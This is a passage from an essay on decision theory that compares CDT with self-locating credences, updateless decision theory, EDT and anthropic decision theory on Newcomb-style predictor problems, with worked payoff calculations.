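Since only the product of the weight and the influence is fixed, an agent can account for the predictor's errors by lowering either one. If it lowers both in full, it counts the same errors twice. For example, it might make the plausible-sounding argument that a 75% predictor is only half a copy of itself, and that its choice as that half-copy would only half determine the prediction.

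The mistake changes the choice when the transparent box holds $1,000 and the prize is only $3,000, but not at the usual stakes.

| How the agent discounts | Weight | Influence | Credence in being the predictor | Causal advantage of one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the weight only | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 | $333 |
| Through the influence only | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | $250 |
| Through both | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | −$167 |

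An agent that discounts twice takes both boxes and wins $1,750 on average, instead of the $2,250 it could have won by taking one.

For a predictor with accuracy R, the correct product is 2R − 1, but discounting twice gives (2R − 1)². The error changes the choice whenever K/M, the ratio of the sure sum to the prize, lies between these two numbers. For the 75% predictor, the range is 1/4 to 1/2. At the usual stakes, the error changes the choice only if the accuracy is between 50.05% and about 51.6%.

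Some predictors do have two separate defects. Suppose the predictor runs an exact simulation in only half of all games and fills the box at random in the rest. In half of the simulated games, an assistant loses the result and also fills the box at random. Applying both discounts is then correct, and their product is 1/4. This predictor's accuracy is 62.5%, and 2 × 0.625 − 1 is also 1/4. An agent that knows the predictor's accuracy can check whether it has counted the same defect twice by comparing the product of its discounts with twice the accuracy minus 1.

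### Which policies the rule approves

Cooper and colleagues prove that the choice of weights never affects which policies CDT approves if the dependence function is differentiable, meaning that it has a slope at every policy. CDT with Generalised Generalised Thirding approves a policy exactly when the expected result, judged before the problem begins, does not slope upwards in the direction of any act. The best policy always meets this condition. So does a policy that a small shift would improve, as long as the gain shrinks faster than the shift.

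To see why, suppose the agent shifts its policy slightly towards some act. Each dependant then has a small chance of behaving differently, and the chance that two of them do so in the same game is far smaller still. For a small enough shift, the total effect is therefore just the sum of the effects of changing one dependant at a time. CDT considers the same single changes, but averages them using the agent's credences. This gives the equation

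total weight × causal advantage = slope of the expected result,

where the total includes the original and counts each dependant as often as it is expected to act. The right-hand side does not involve the weights, so if the total weight doubles, the advantage halves and keeps its sign.

For example, multiplying the advantage in the earlier table by 1 plus the predictor's weight gives $499,000 for each of the four solutions for the 75% predictor. This is also the difference between the average winnings from always one-boxing ($750,000) and always two-boxing ($251,000).

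Bad policies can pass the same test. With the three-run twin, a CDT agent still approves of cooperating with probability 0.36, which has the worst expected score of any policy. No choice of weights could exclude this policy, because the slope there is zero and remains zero when divided by any total weight. To avoid such policies, an agent has to compare whole policies, and its self-locating credences don't help it do that.

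An agent's search method may affect which CDT-approved policy it settles on. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* compares search methods on 61 problems in which an agent forgets what it has done, including some based on testing AI agents in simulations. The standard method, gradient descent, repeatedly moves the policy in the direction of steepest improvement. Regret matching, another family of methods, favours acts that would have done better in earlier rounds. It usually found CDT-approved policies much faster than gradient descent, and their expected results were at least as good and often better. So two agents with the same credences and decision theory could settle on policies with different expected results.

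The rule is also sensitive to tiny changes in the predictor. As a new example, add a ripple to the 75% predictor, so that it fills the box with probability

0.25 + 0.5p + 0.001 × sin(1000p).

This never differs from the original probability by more than a tenth of a percentage point, and detecting the difference would take an enormous number of games. But the slope now varies between about −0.5 and 1.5. At the usual stakes, CDT approves the policy of taking one box about 0.2% of the time, because that policy is at the top of a ripple. The policy wins about $253,000 on average, while always taking one box wins about $751,000. Without the ripple, CDT approves only one-boxing. An agent that knows its predictor only approximately may therefore not know which policies CDT approves, even if it knows very well how much each policy would win.

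### Predictors that react to the slightest chance

If the dependence function jumps, it has no slope at the jump, so the rule gives no weights there. Cooper and colleagues prove that no theory of self-locating belief that meets two modest requirements can handle every such case.

They call a theory *faithful* if it meets two conditions whenever an exact copy, something that always follows the agent's policy, has a positive chance of existing. The agent must have some credence in being that copy, and must believe that, if it is, choosing an act makes the copy more likely to perform the act. They call a theory *fanciful* if it gives credence to situations that have no chance of arising under the agent's policy. A reasonable theory should be faithful and not fanciful, and Generalised Generalised Thirding meets both conditions wherever it applies.

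In their counterexample, an agent will receive a bottle of wine. The day before, a demon predicts whether there is any chance that the agent will drink it, and poisons the wine if there is. Drinking safe wine is worth 1, not drinking is worth 0, and drinking poisoned wine is worth −100. The best policy is never to drink, since even a one-in-a-million chance of drinking means the wine is poisoned.

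Suppose the agent expects never to drink. There are two possibilities.

- If the agent is the demon's prediction, its choice affects only whether the wine is poisoned. The original will not drink it either way, so the agent has no reason to prefer one act to the other.
- If the agent is the original, the wine must be safe, because the demon predicted that it would not drink. Drinking would therefore gain 1.

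A faithful theory gives the second possibility some credence, so an agent following CDT prefers to drink and cannot approve the best policy. A fanciful theory could avoid this by having the agent give some credence to the wine being poisoned; just over a hundredth of the credence it gives to safe wine would be enough. But the agent would then believe in a possible poisoned bottle that, given its own policy, has no chance of existing. An unfaithful theory could avoid the problem by making the agent certain that it is the demon's prediction. This is hardly better, because the agent would be certain of this while actually holding the bottle.

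The source of the difficulty is easier to see with a less sensitive demon, one that runs the agent N times independently and poisons the wine if any run drinks. The dependence function then has a slope everywhere. For an agent that expects never to drink, the slope is N, so the demon's weight must be at least N. With 1,000 runs and a weight of 1 for the original, the agent's credence in being the original is at most 1 in 1,001. The best policy is now to drink about once in 202,000 chances, and CDT approves it. As N grows, the best policy approaches never drinking, and the agent's credence in being the original approaches zero. At the limit, the agent would have to be certain that it is not the original, which a faithful theory forbids.

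Giving up both requirements helps little. Cooper and colleagues also consider a decision problem in which the agent's policy determines two successive choices and the dependence function is a staircase. With 100 steps, an agent that performs an act with probability 0.574 behaves as if the probability were 0.57. The payoff is 0 if neither choice is to perform the act, 1 if one is, and some other amount if both are. That amount determines which step is best.

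The credences given by a theory of self-locating belief must not depend on the payoffs, so they have to be the same for every value of that amount. To approve a policy at every value for which the policy's step is best, the theory has to imply that the agent's act makes no difference. CDT is then indifferent and approves every policy that mixes the two acts. So a theory that always approved the best policy here would also approve almost any other. A staircase with enough steps is practically indistinguishable from a straight line, which causes no problem.

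Whether these jumps matter depends on how the predictor gets its information. A predictor that only watches people behave could never distinguish a one-in-a-billion chance of drinking from no chance. But one that can read a computer program might find the line that makes a random choice, however rarely that choice leads to a drink.

### Beliefs made to fit the policy

An agent usually works out where it is likely to be and then decides what to do. Cooper and colleagues instead start with policies they already consider good and look for beliefs that justify them. A critic can object that a suitably invented belief could justify almost any choice.

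The method requires the credences to be independent of the payoffs, so an agent may not become more confident that it is the model because the prize has grown. The same credences have to justify one-boxing when the 75% predictor offers $3,000 and two-boxing when it offers $1,500, and they do. Cooper and colleagues also describe the result as a kind of equilibrium, in which the agent's beliefs are correct in the relevant respects given its policy, and the policy is optimal given those beliefs. This description is fair because the agent is right about how small changes to its policy would change the expected result.

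But an agent can be right about that without having a good reason for its beliefs about where it is. One agent might be 33% confident of being the predictor and another 90% confident, and both could be equally correct in this sense. Their bets don't show which is better informed. Newcomb's problem is a bet on being the model, in which the agent risks the sure sum to win the prize, and with the 75% predictor, both agents accept the bet whenever the prize is more than twice the sure sum.

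Cremin (2026), in *Sleeping Newcomb*, proves a related result about games in which an agent does not know which of several identical-looking decision points it has reached. A Bayesian who can commit to a plan in advance behaves exactly like an agent who cannot commit but holds "one-boxer" beliefs, which Cremin calls incorrect. This undermines the inference from good behaviour to true beliefs, since mistaken beliefs can produce the same behaviour as a good plan. The theorem is not about Generalised Generalised Thirding, however, and does not show that its credences are false. Cremin also finds that randomising always reconciles thirding with planning when there is one agent, but not always when several agents wake different numbers of times. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorem covers a single agent with a single set of payoffs, so it does not settle the cases with several agents.

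Theorists often test beliefs by the choices they lead to. Conitzer, in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, describes this as a natural way to approach the dispute between halfers and thirders. A theorist turns Sleeping Beauty into a decision problem, works out how each side's beliefs would lead someone to act, and asks whether those acts look reasonable from outside the situation. Theorists use this method to choose between beliefs that people already have other reasons to hold. But when the predictor is a table of categories, the agent seems to have no reason to think it might be the predictor apart from the choices that belief leads to.

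Some theorists trust such tests less. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* defends combining EDT with a rule for self-locating belief, against people who reject one or the other because the two together recommend strange choices. Anyone who thinks that strange choices do not refute a credence should also doubt that good choices can establish one.

A causal theorist may not even accept that the policies are good. Cooper and colleagues treat a policy as evidence of the prediction, and they acknowledge that judging policies by their effects may give a different answer. Suppose the predictor relies on the agent's DNA at birth. Committing to one-boxing as an adult does not change her DNA, so at any time after her birth, the plan with the best effects is to take both boxes. Generalised Generalised Thirding still gives positive weight to the possibility that she is the prediction, in this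 case the result of a DNA test, as long as her policy is evidence of her genes.

The rule does satisfy one traditional requirement of CDT. Neal quotes David Lewis as insisting that an agent weigh the possible causal set-ups by credences that are not conditional on the act it is considering. Generalised Generalised Thirding calculates its credences for the policy the agent expects to follow, and keeps them fixed while comparing acts. But it calculates them from what the policy indicates about the prediction, so they already depend on the evidential reasoning that Lewis wanted to exclude. A causal theorist who would take both boxes in the DNA case has no reason to adopt these credences, and someone who is happy to judge policies as evidence can compare the policies' expected results directly.

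## Deciding without a credence about being the model

An agent that compares whole policies doesn't need to know how likely it is to be the predictor's model. It follows the policy with the best expected result, as judged before the problem begins. This is the central idea of updateless decision theory (UDT), so called because the agent doesn't update the probabilities behind its decisions when it learns more about its situation. The choice between thirding and halfing therefore doesn't affect what it does, as DiGiovanni notes in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*.

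### Choosing a policy in advance

Take the predictor that fills the opaque box with probability 0.75 for a one-boxer and 0.25 for a two-boxer, with $1,000 in the transparent box and a prize of $3,000. An agent that takes one box with probability p wins, on average,

$3,000 × (0.25 + 0.5p) + $1,000 × (1 − p) = $1,750 + $500p,

so it should always take one box. The predictor's resemblance to the agent matters only through the 0.5, which is how strongly the prediction varies with the policy. Extra runs and thicker wires don't appear in the sum unless they change the predictions.

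An agent that compares policies also avoids some of the problems that CDT agents face. With the majority-of-three predictor, it chooses the best policy directly, so it cannot get stuck at always taking both boxes. When a demon poisons the wine of anyone with the slightest chance of drinking it, the agent never drinks.

Wei Dai distinguishes two early versions of UDT in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. An agent using UDT1 chooses the best output for the input it has received, while an agent using UDT1.1 chooses a whole rule from inputs to outputs. Suppose someone copies an agent, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and pays each of them $10 if one picks A and the other picks B. Copy 1 has no reason to prefer either letter if it considers only its own output, but both copies get the money if they follow the rule "A if 1, B if 2". Each copy already knows which one it is, so no self-locating credence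 could help them.

The drawback is that an agent may have to make sacrifices for the sake of possibilities it knows are not real. In a problem called counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a fair coin. On Tails it asks the agent for $100, and on Heads it pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on Tails. If being willing to pay raises the chance of that prediction by 0.5, this willingness is worth

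½ × 0.5 × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $2,450

before the toss. An updateless agent therefore pays even after seeing Tails, when it has nothing to gain. DiGiovanni would approve of a commitment to pay made before the toss, but sees no reason for an agent to pay if it first meets the problem afterwards.

### Links between decisions

*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) also avoids self-locating credences. In one example, Sleeping Beauty can buy a coupon at each waking that pays £1 if the coin landed Tails. If she adds up the gains from all her wakings, buying at a price of x pounds is worth ½ × 2(1 − x) − ½x, so she should buy at any price below about 67p. If she averages the gains over her wakings, it is worth ½(1 − x) − ½x, so she should buy only below 50p. We would expect the same prices from a thirder and a halfer, but here the difference comes from her values,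 not her beliefs about the coin.

Armstrong handles agents that are not identical by using "linkings", which restrict the combinations of choices two agents can make. A linking is self-confirming if it comes true whenever both agents believe it. An agent following anthropic decision theory accepts such a linking with any agent that would do the same. It then chooses the act with the best expected result given the linking, using the probabilities an outsider would give to the coin.

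This works well for the coin-tossing predictor, which guesses on Heads and follows an exact simulation on Tails. The original and the simulation both accept that they will make the same choice. With a prize of $3,000, they therefore compare the same averages as an updateless agent, $2,250 for taking one box and $1,750 for taking two, and take one.

A crude model is harder to handle this way. In Armstrong's example, two Beauties each have an independent 50% chance of valuing the coupon at 5p extra for its colour, but they can still accept that they will choose alike at prices below 67p or above 72p. If a model will only probably choose as the agent does, the strength of the linking has to reflect how alike they are. Armstrong leaves uncertain linkings for later work, partly because agents who differ may have to bargain over the gains. That obstacle seems minor here, since an original and a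 model that both want the original to have the money have nothing to bargain over. A more serious obstacle is that a model that is just a table of categories cannot accept a linking at all.

### EDT and counting copies twice

EDT accounts for the likeness in the probability of each prediction given the agent's act. For the 75% predictor, this gives the same $2,250 and $1,750 as long as the agent doesn't also adjust its credences for the number of copies. The table shows what happens if it does, for the coin-tossing version of the predictor with $1,000 in the transparent box.

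| Method | Advantage of one-boxing, prize $3,000 | Advantage of one-boxing, prize $1,800 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing policies | $500 | −$100 |
| EDT with halfing | $500 | −$100 |
| EDT with thirding | $1,000 | $200 |
| CDT with thirding | $333 | −$67 |

Thirding raises the agent's credence in Tails from 1/2 to 2/3, because there are two choosers on Tails. Under EDT, the agent then treats its own act as showing what both choosers do, so it counts the second chooser twice, once in the credence and once in the expected result. With a prize of $1,800, the agent takes one box and wins $1,350 on average, although it would win $1,450 by taking both.

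Rachael Briggs showed that this combination can lead to a certain loss. In one version, Beauty accepts a bet on Sunday that wins $17 on Heads and loses $14 on Tails. At each waking she can accept another, which loses $19 on Heads and wins $6 on Tails. If she thirds and follows EDT, she values the second bet at

1/3 × (−$19) + 2/3 × 2 × $6 = $1.67,

because on Tails she expects to accept it twice. If she takes every bet, she ends up $2 poorer however the coin lands.

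In Paul Christiano's example, a calculator that is right 99% of the time reports that a mathematical statement is true. Beforehand, the statement had seemed as likely to be true as false. Christiano thinks the right betting odds are clearly 99 to 1. Suppose a hundred copies of a person each consult such a calculator, and each cares about the group's total winnings. About 99 of them see this report if the statement is true, but only about one does if it is false. A copy who updates on the report and also counts all the copies who will bet the same way multiplies 99 by 99, and accepts odds of up to 9,801 to 1.

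DiGiovanni accepts these results but still defends combining updating with EDT. If Beauty can bind herself on Sunday, before she has anything to update on, she can see that the full set of bets loses money and commit to taking only the first. If she cannot bind herself, she wakes with reason to think Tails more likely, and her Sunday bet doesn't affect whether the new one is worth taking. The problem also arises only if she follows EDT and cares about the other copies, and it would be odd for her to change her credence in Tails because she had become more selfish or more sympathetic to CDT.

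A commenter on DiGiovanni's post compares combining thirding with EDT to mixing purple paint. You can add the red before or after the blue, but if you do both, you get the wrong colour. DiGiovanni replies that thirding and EDT do different jobs, since thirding is about what to believe and EDT is about what to do. The reply is consistent, but an agent that combines them must accept the $100 loss if it meets the $1,800 case without a chance to commit beforehand.

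Giving up updating doesn't always help, either. In another of DiGiovanni's examples, ten people enter a room and someone tosses a coin. On Heads, one person picked at random gets a red jacket, and on Tails all ten do. Anyone in red may accept a bet that costs $1 on Tails and pays a larger sum on Heads. Judged before the toss, the bet is worth taking only if it pays more than $10, because each person is ten times as likely to be offered it on Tails.

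Suppose the ten reason in similar but not identical ways, so that when one accepts, the chance that each of the others accepts goes up by 0.3 (a figure chosen for illustration). Each cares equally about everyone's money. An EDT agent who doesn't update counts her own dollar plus 0.3 of a dollar for each of the nine others, so she accepts any bet that pays more than $3.70. If she updates as a thirder, she accepts only bets that pay more than $37. To arrive at a threshold of $10, she would have to give Tails about 2.7 times the weight of Heads, which is between the halfer's 1 and the thirder's 10. An EDT agent who wants her choices to match the best policy may therefore need a fractional weight after all, because the other people are only partly like her.

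### From how much exists to how much one cares

Dai moved away from UDASSA before developing UDT, partly because of a thought experiment. A mad scientist uploads a person into a computer, rolls a fair ten-sided die, and offers to support her family if she correctly guesses whether it shows 0. If it does, he makes 90 duplicates of her before she answers, and they all run identically and give the same answer. If every copy counts equally, she should be 91% confident that the die shows 0. But Dai would say "not 0", because that answer is right nine times out of ten and her family benefits only once however many copies of her there are.

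Commenters point out that this doesn't prove the 91% wrong, since a credence can be correct without being the right number to use when betting. One adds that UDASSA might not give 91%, because a program needs extra bits to pick out each duplicate.

Dai concluded that the measure of the outcomes an agent can affect matters, rather than the measure of its own experience. If people don't reason as though they were drawn at random from a pool of experiences, the pool needs no objective measure. People can instead weight outcomes by how much they care about them, and different people can use different weights. Dai had also stopped expecting to find an objective measure. A measure based on a universal machine requires choosing the machine, and it covers only computable structures. These are a small part of mathematics, and nobody can be sure that the rest doesn't exist. A measure based on descriptions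 in set theory would cover more, but it would require choosing a set theory, and it would still leave out a device that could decide the truth of every statement about sets.

For the money in Newcomb's problem, this does remove the counting problem. The prize goes to one original, and an agent that cares only about that prize can ignore how many models there are and how much experience they have. The problem returns when the copies themselves receive something. Suppose Beauty values her second waking's gains at a fraction c of her first's. By the same method as before, the highest price she should pay for the coupon is

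(1 + c) / (2 + c) pounds,

which is 50p if c is 0, 60p if c is 0.5 and about 67p if c is 1. A thirder who gave the second waking a weight of c would pay exactly these prices, so the fraction has only moved from her beliefs into her values.

An agent who cares about the average welfare of a population still has to count its members. Armstrong shows that the most such a Beauty will pay rises from 50p when she is the only member to about 57p with one other person and about 66p with a hundred others. She would therefore have to decide whether a crude copy counts as a member.

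Whether the move is an improvement depends on why she cares. If she cares about a copy because of how much experience it has, she still needs to find out how much that is. If she has no further reason for caring, she can set c at 0.5 without making a factual mistake, but no argument about wires or memories could show that she should have chosen 0.3.

### Running a model by accident

An updateless agent must work out what would follow from each policy, which can be difficult when other agents are doing the same. Dai describes a prisoner's dilemma between two UDT1 agents, A and B. A must choose within 10¹⁰⁰ steps of computation, but B has far more. While B looks for proofs about what follows from its options, it is likely to simulate A in full, without having set out to, and discover what A does. B then treats A's choice as settled and defects. Dai calls this the "unintentional simulation"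 problem.

Dai's proposed solution, UDT2, has an agent choose which program to turn itself into and how long to think before doing so. A could become a program that simulates both original agents and cooperates only if both turn themselves into that same program in time. B would then have a reason to do the same. Dai was not very happy with the proposal, but it shows that how long an agent thinks can matter as much as what it concludes.

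The same is true in one of Dai's variants of Newcomb's problem. The predictor runs an exact simulation of the agent for 10¹⁰⁰ steps and fills the opaque box only if the simulation has chosen one box by then. The agent can run for 10²⁰⁰ steps without penalty. If it uses them all, the simulation will not have finished, and the box will be empty even if the agent eventually takes one box. In that case the prediction is wrong, although the model matches the agent at every step it runs. The prediction depends on how long the agent takes to decide, and a policy that lists only the agent's final choices leaves this out.

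### Whether CDT needs rescuing

Some critics of CDT say that uncertainty about who one is cannot save the theory, even if such uncertainty leads it to the right answer when a predictor runs simulations. Their best example involves two copies of a deterministic program, which receive the same inputs in distant rooms. Each can send $1,000,000 to the other or keep $1,000 for itself, and each cares only about its own money. They are certain to choose alike, so each gets $1,000,000 if they send and $1,000 if they keep. Under CDT, each copy keeps the $1,000. Sending would cost it $1,000 whichever copy it is, so its credence about which one it is cannot change its choice.

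The critics add that the twins could know which of them is which, as Dorothea does from her red shoes, and still choose alike. Cooper and colleagues derive credences from dependence for cases like this, but these credences would favour sending only if each twin, supposing that it was the other, still wanted the first twin to have the money, which selfish twins would not.

Neal thinks CDT is right as it stands, provided we ask how the predictor works. In one example, a predictor in a town settled by Norwegians and Italians is 80% accurate, using something like church membership lists, library loans or bowling scores. Neal argues that if you knew how this information was connected to people's choices, you would see that taking both boxes was better, whatever the connection. Taking both should therefore also be better when you don't know the connection. When the predictor simulates your thoughts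 instead, CDT favours one box, as before.

To support two-boxing in the first case, Neal describes an "impersonal" problem in which the predictor makes the same prediction for everyone in a population. It fills everyone's opaque box if most of them would take one box, and nobody's otherwise. Participants know only that the proportion of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%. Someone who thinks these equally likely and considers herself typical should be 80% confident that the prediction matches her choice, so EDT favors one-boxing by $599,000. But everyone's opaque box has the same contents, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers.

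This makes it harder to rely on the complaint that one-boxers end up richer. It is less decisive against one-boxing when predictions are individual, because one-boxers then do find the prize more often. A committed evidential theorist could also accept one-boxing in the impersonal problem.

Crude models are a problem for both sides. On Neal's view, two equally accurate predictors can call for different choices because only one runs a conscious simulation. Neal would treat an unconscious simulation the same way as a table of categories, but doesn't argue for this, and finds it hard to say whether there is any middle ground. An agent that is unsure about a crude model therefore still needs a credence about it. If the model's choice would raise the chance of the prize by 0.5, thirding favours taking one box at the usual stakes once the agent is more than 0.2% confident that the model is conscious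 and shares the agent's evidence.

Someone who decides by correlation avoids that question, but has to leave $1,000 behind because of library loans. Partial likeness can also lead to strange advice. In Neal's example, a selfish voter is both tolerant and conscientious. Tolerant people tend to be liberal, as she is, while conscientious people tend to be conservative. She treats her decision to vote as evidence of what other conscientious people will do, but not of what anyone else will do. Her voting would then be evidence of a high conservative turnout, so EDT gives her a reason to stay at home.

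Under functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. Neal finds it unclear what the theory implies when the predictor uses categories. If it favours taking two boxes in that case, its supporters can no longer argue that its followers end up richer. If it favours taking one, the agent has to imagine that its choice changes what earlier participants did, because the predictor learned from them.

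### How well defined correlation is

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) calls the choices of exact copies "logically connected", because one cannot cooperate while the other defects. *Embedded Agency* (2019) mentions the idea that an agent should treat exact copies as fully under its "logical control", with control over approximate models dropping sharply as the correlation weakens. This resembles the discount rule for weights, and it also needs a way to measure the correlation. If the agent and a crude model are both deterministic programs, each has only one output for a given input, so a correlation of 0.8 between them can only describe someone's uncertainty about those outputs.

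*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) builds this uncertainty into its agents. Each agent has beliefs about whole universes, which include its own policy as well as its surroundings. Its act is therefore evidence about its policy, and so about any other agent that shares some of the same subroutines, whether that agent is an exact copy or a partial one. The strength of this evidence follows from Bayes' rule and the agent's initial beliefs. An agent that initially treats its own policy and its surroundings as independent learns nothing about its neighbours from its own acts, however similar they are to it.

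Neal gives an example that shows how much the agent's knowledge matters. Alice and Sue can each send the other $1,000,000 or keep $1,000, and Alice thinks they are both typical of some population. Suppose she knows as much about this population as if she had already watched 2a of its members make the choice, with half of them sending the money. If she sends it herself, the probability she gives to Sue's sending it rises from 1/2 by

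1 / (4a + 2).

The rise is about 0.17 when a is 1, so EDT favours sending, but just under 0.0005 when a is 500, so EDT favours keeping the $1,000. Sue is just as much like Alice in the second case; Alice has only learned more about people in general. Correlation therefore does not measure likeness, and an agent cannot infer it from a description of the model.

People can test the correlation between predictions and choices, which gives it one large advantage over weight. If a predictor has played a thousand games, anyone can count how often it was right, but no experiment could show whether its model deserved a weight of 0.4 or 0.6. Small errors in measuring the correlation also cause only small errors in the expected result of each policy.

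The difficulty is deciding which games to count. A crude model may predict people well when they reason in the usual way, but badly when they choose by counting the letters in a counsellor's name. Suppose the predictor has been right 80% of the time overall, but only 70% of the time for people who have studied decision theory. At the usual stakes, EDT recommends one-boxing on either figure. With $500,000 in the transparent box, one-boxing requires an accuracy above 75%, so an agent who has studied decision theory should take both boxes if she uses the lower figure. She might narrow the group further, to people who have read the same books or share her doubts about CDT, but eventually too few past games would remain for a reliable figure.
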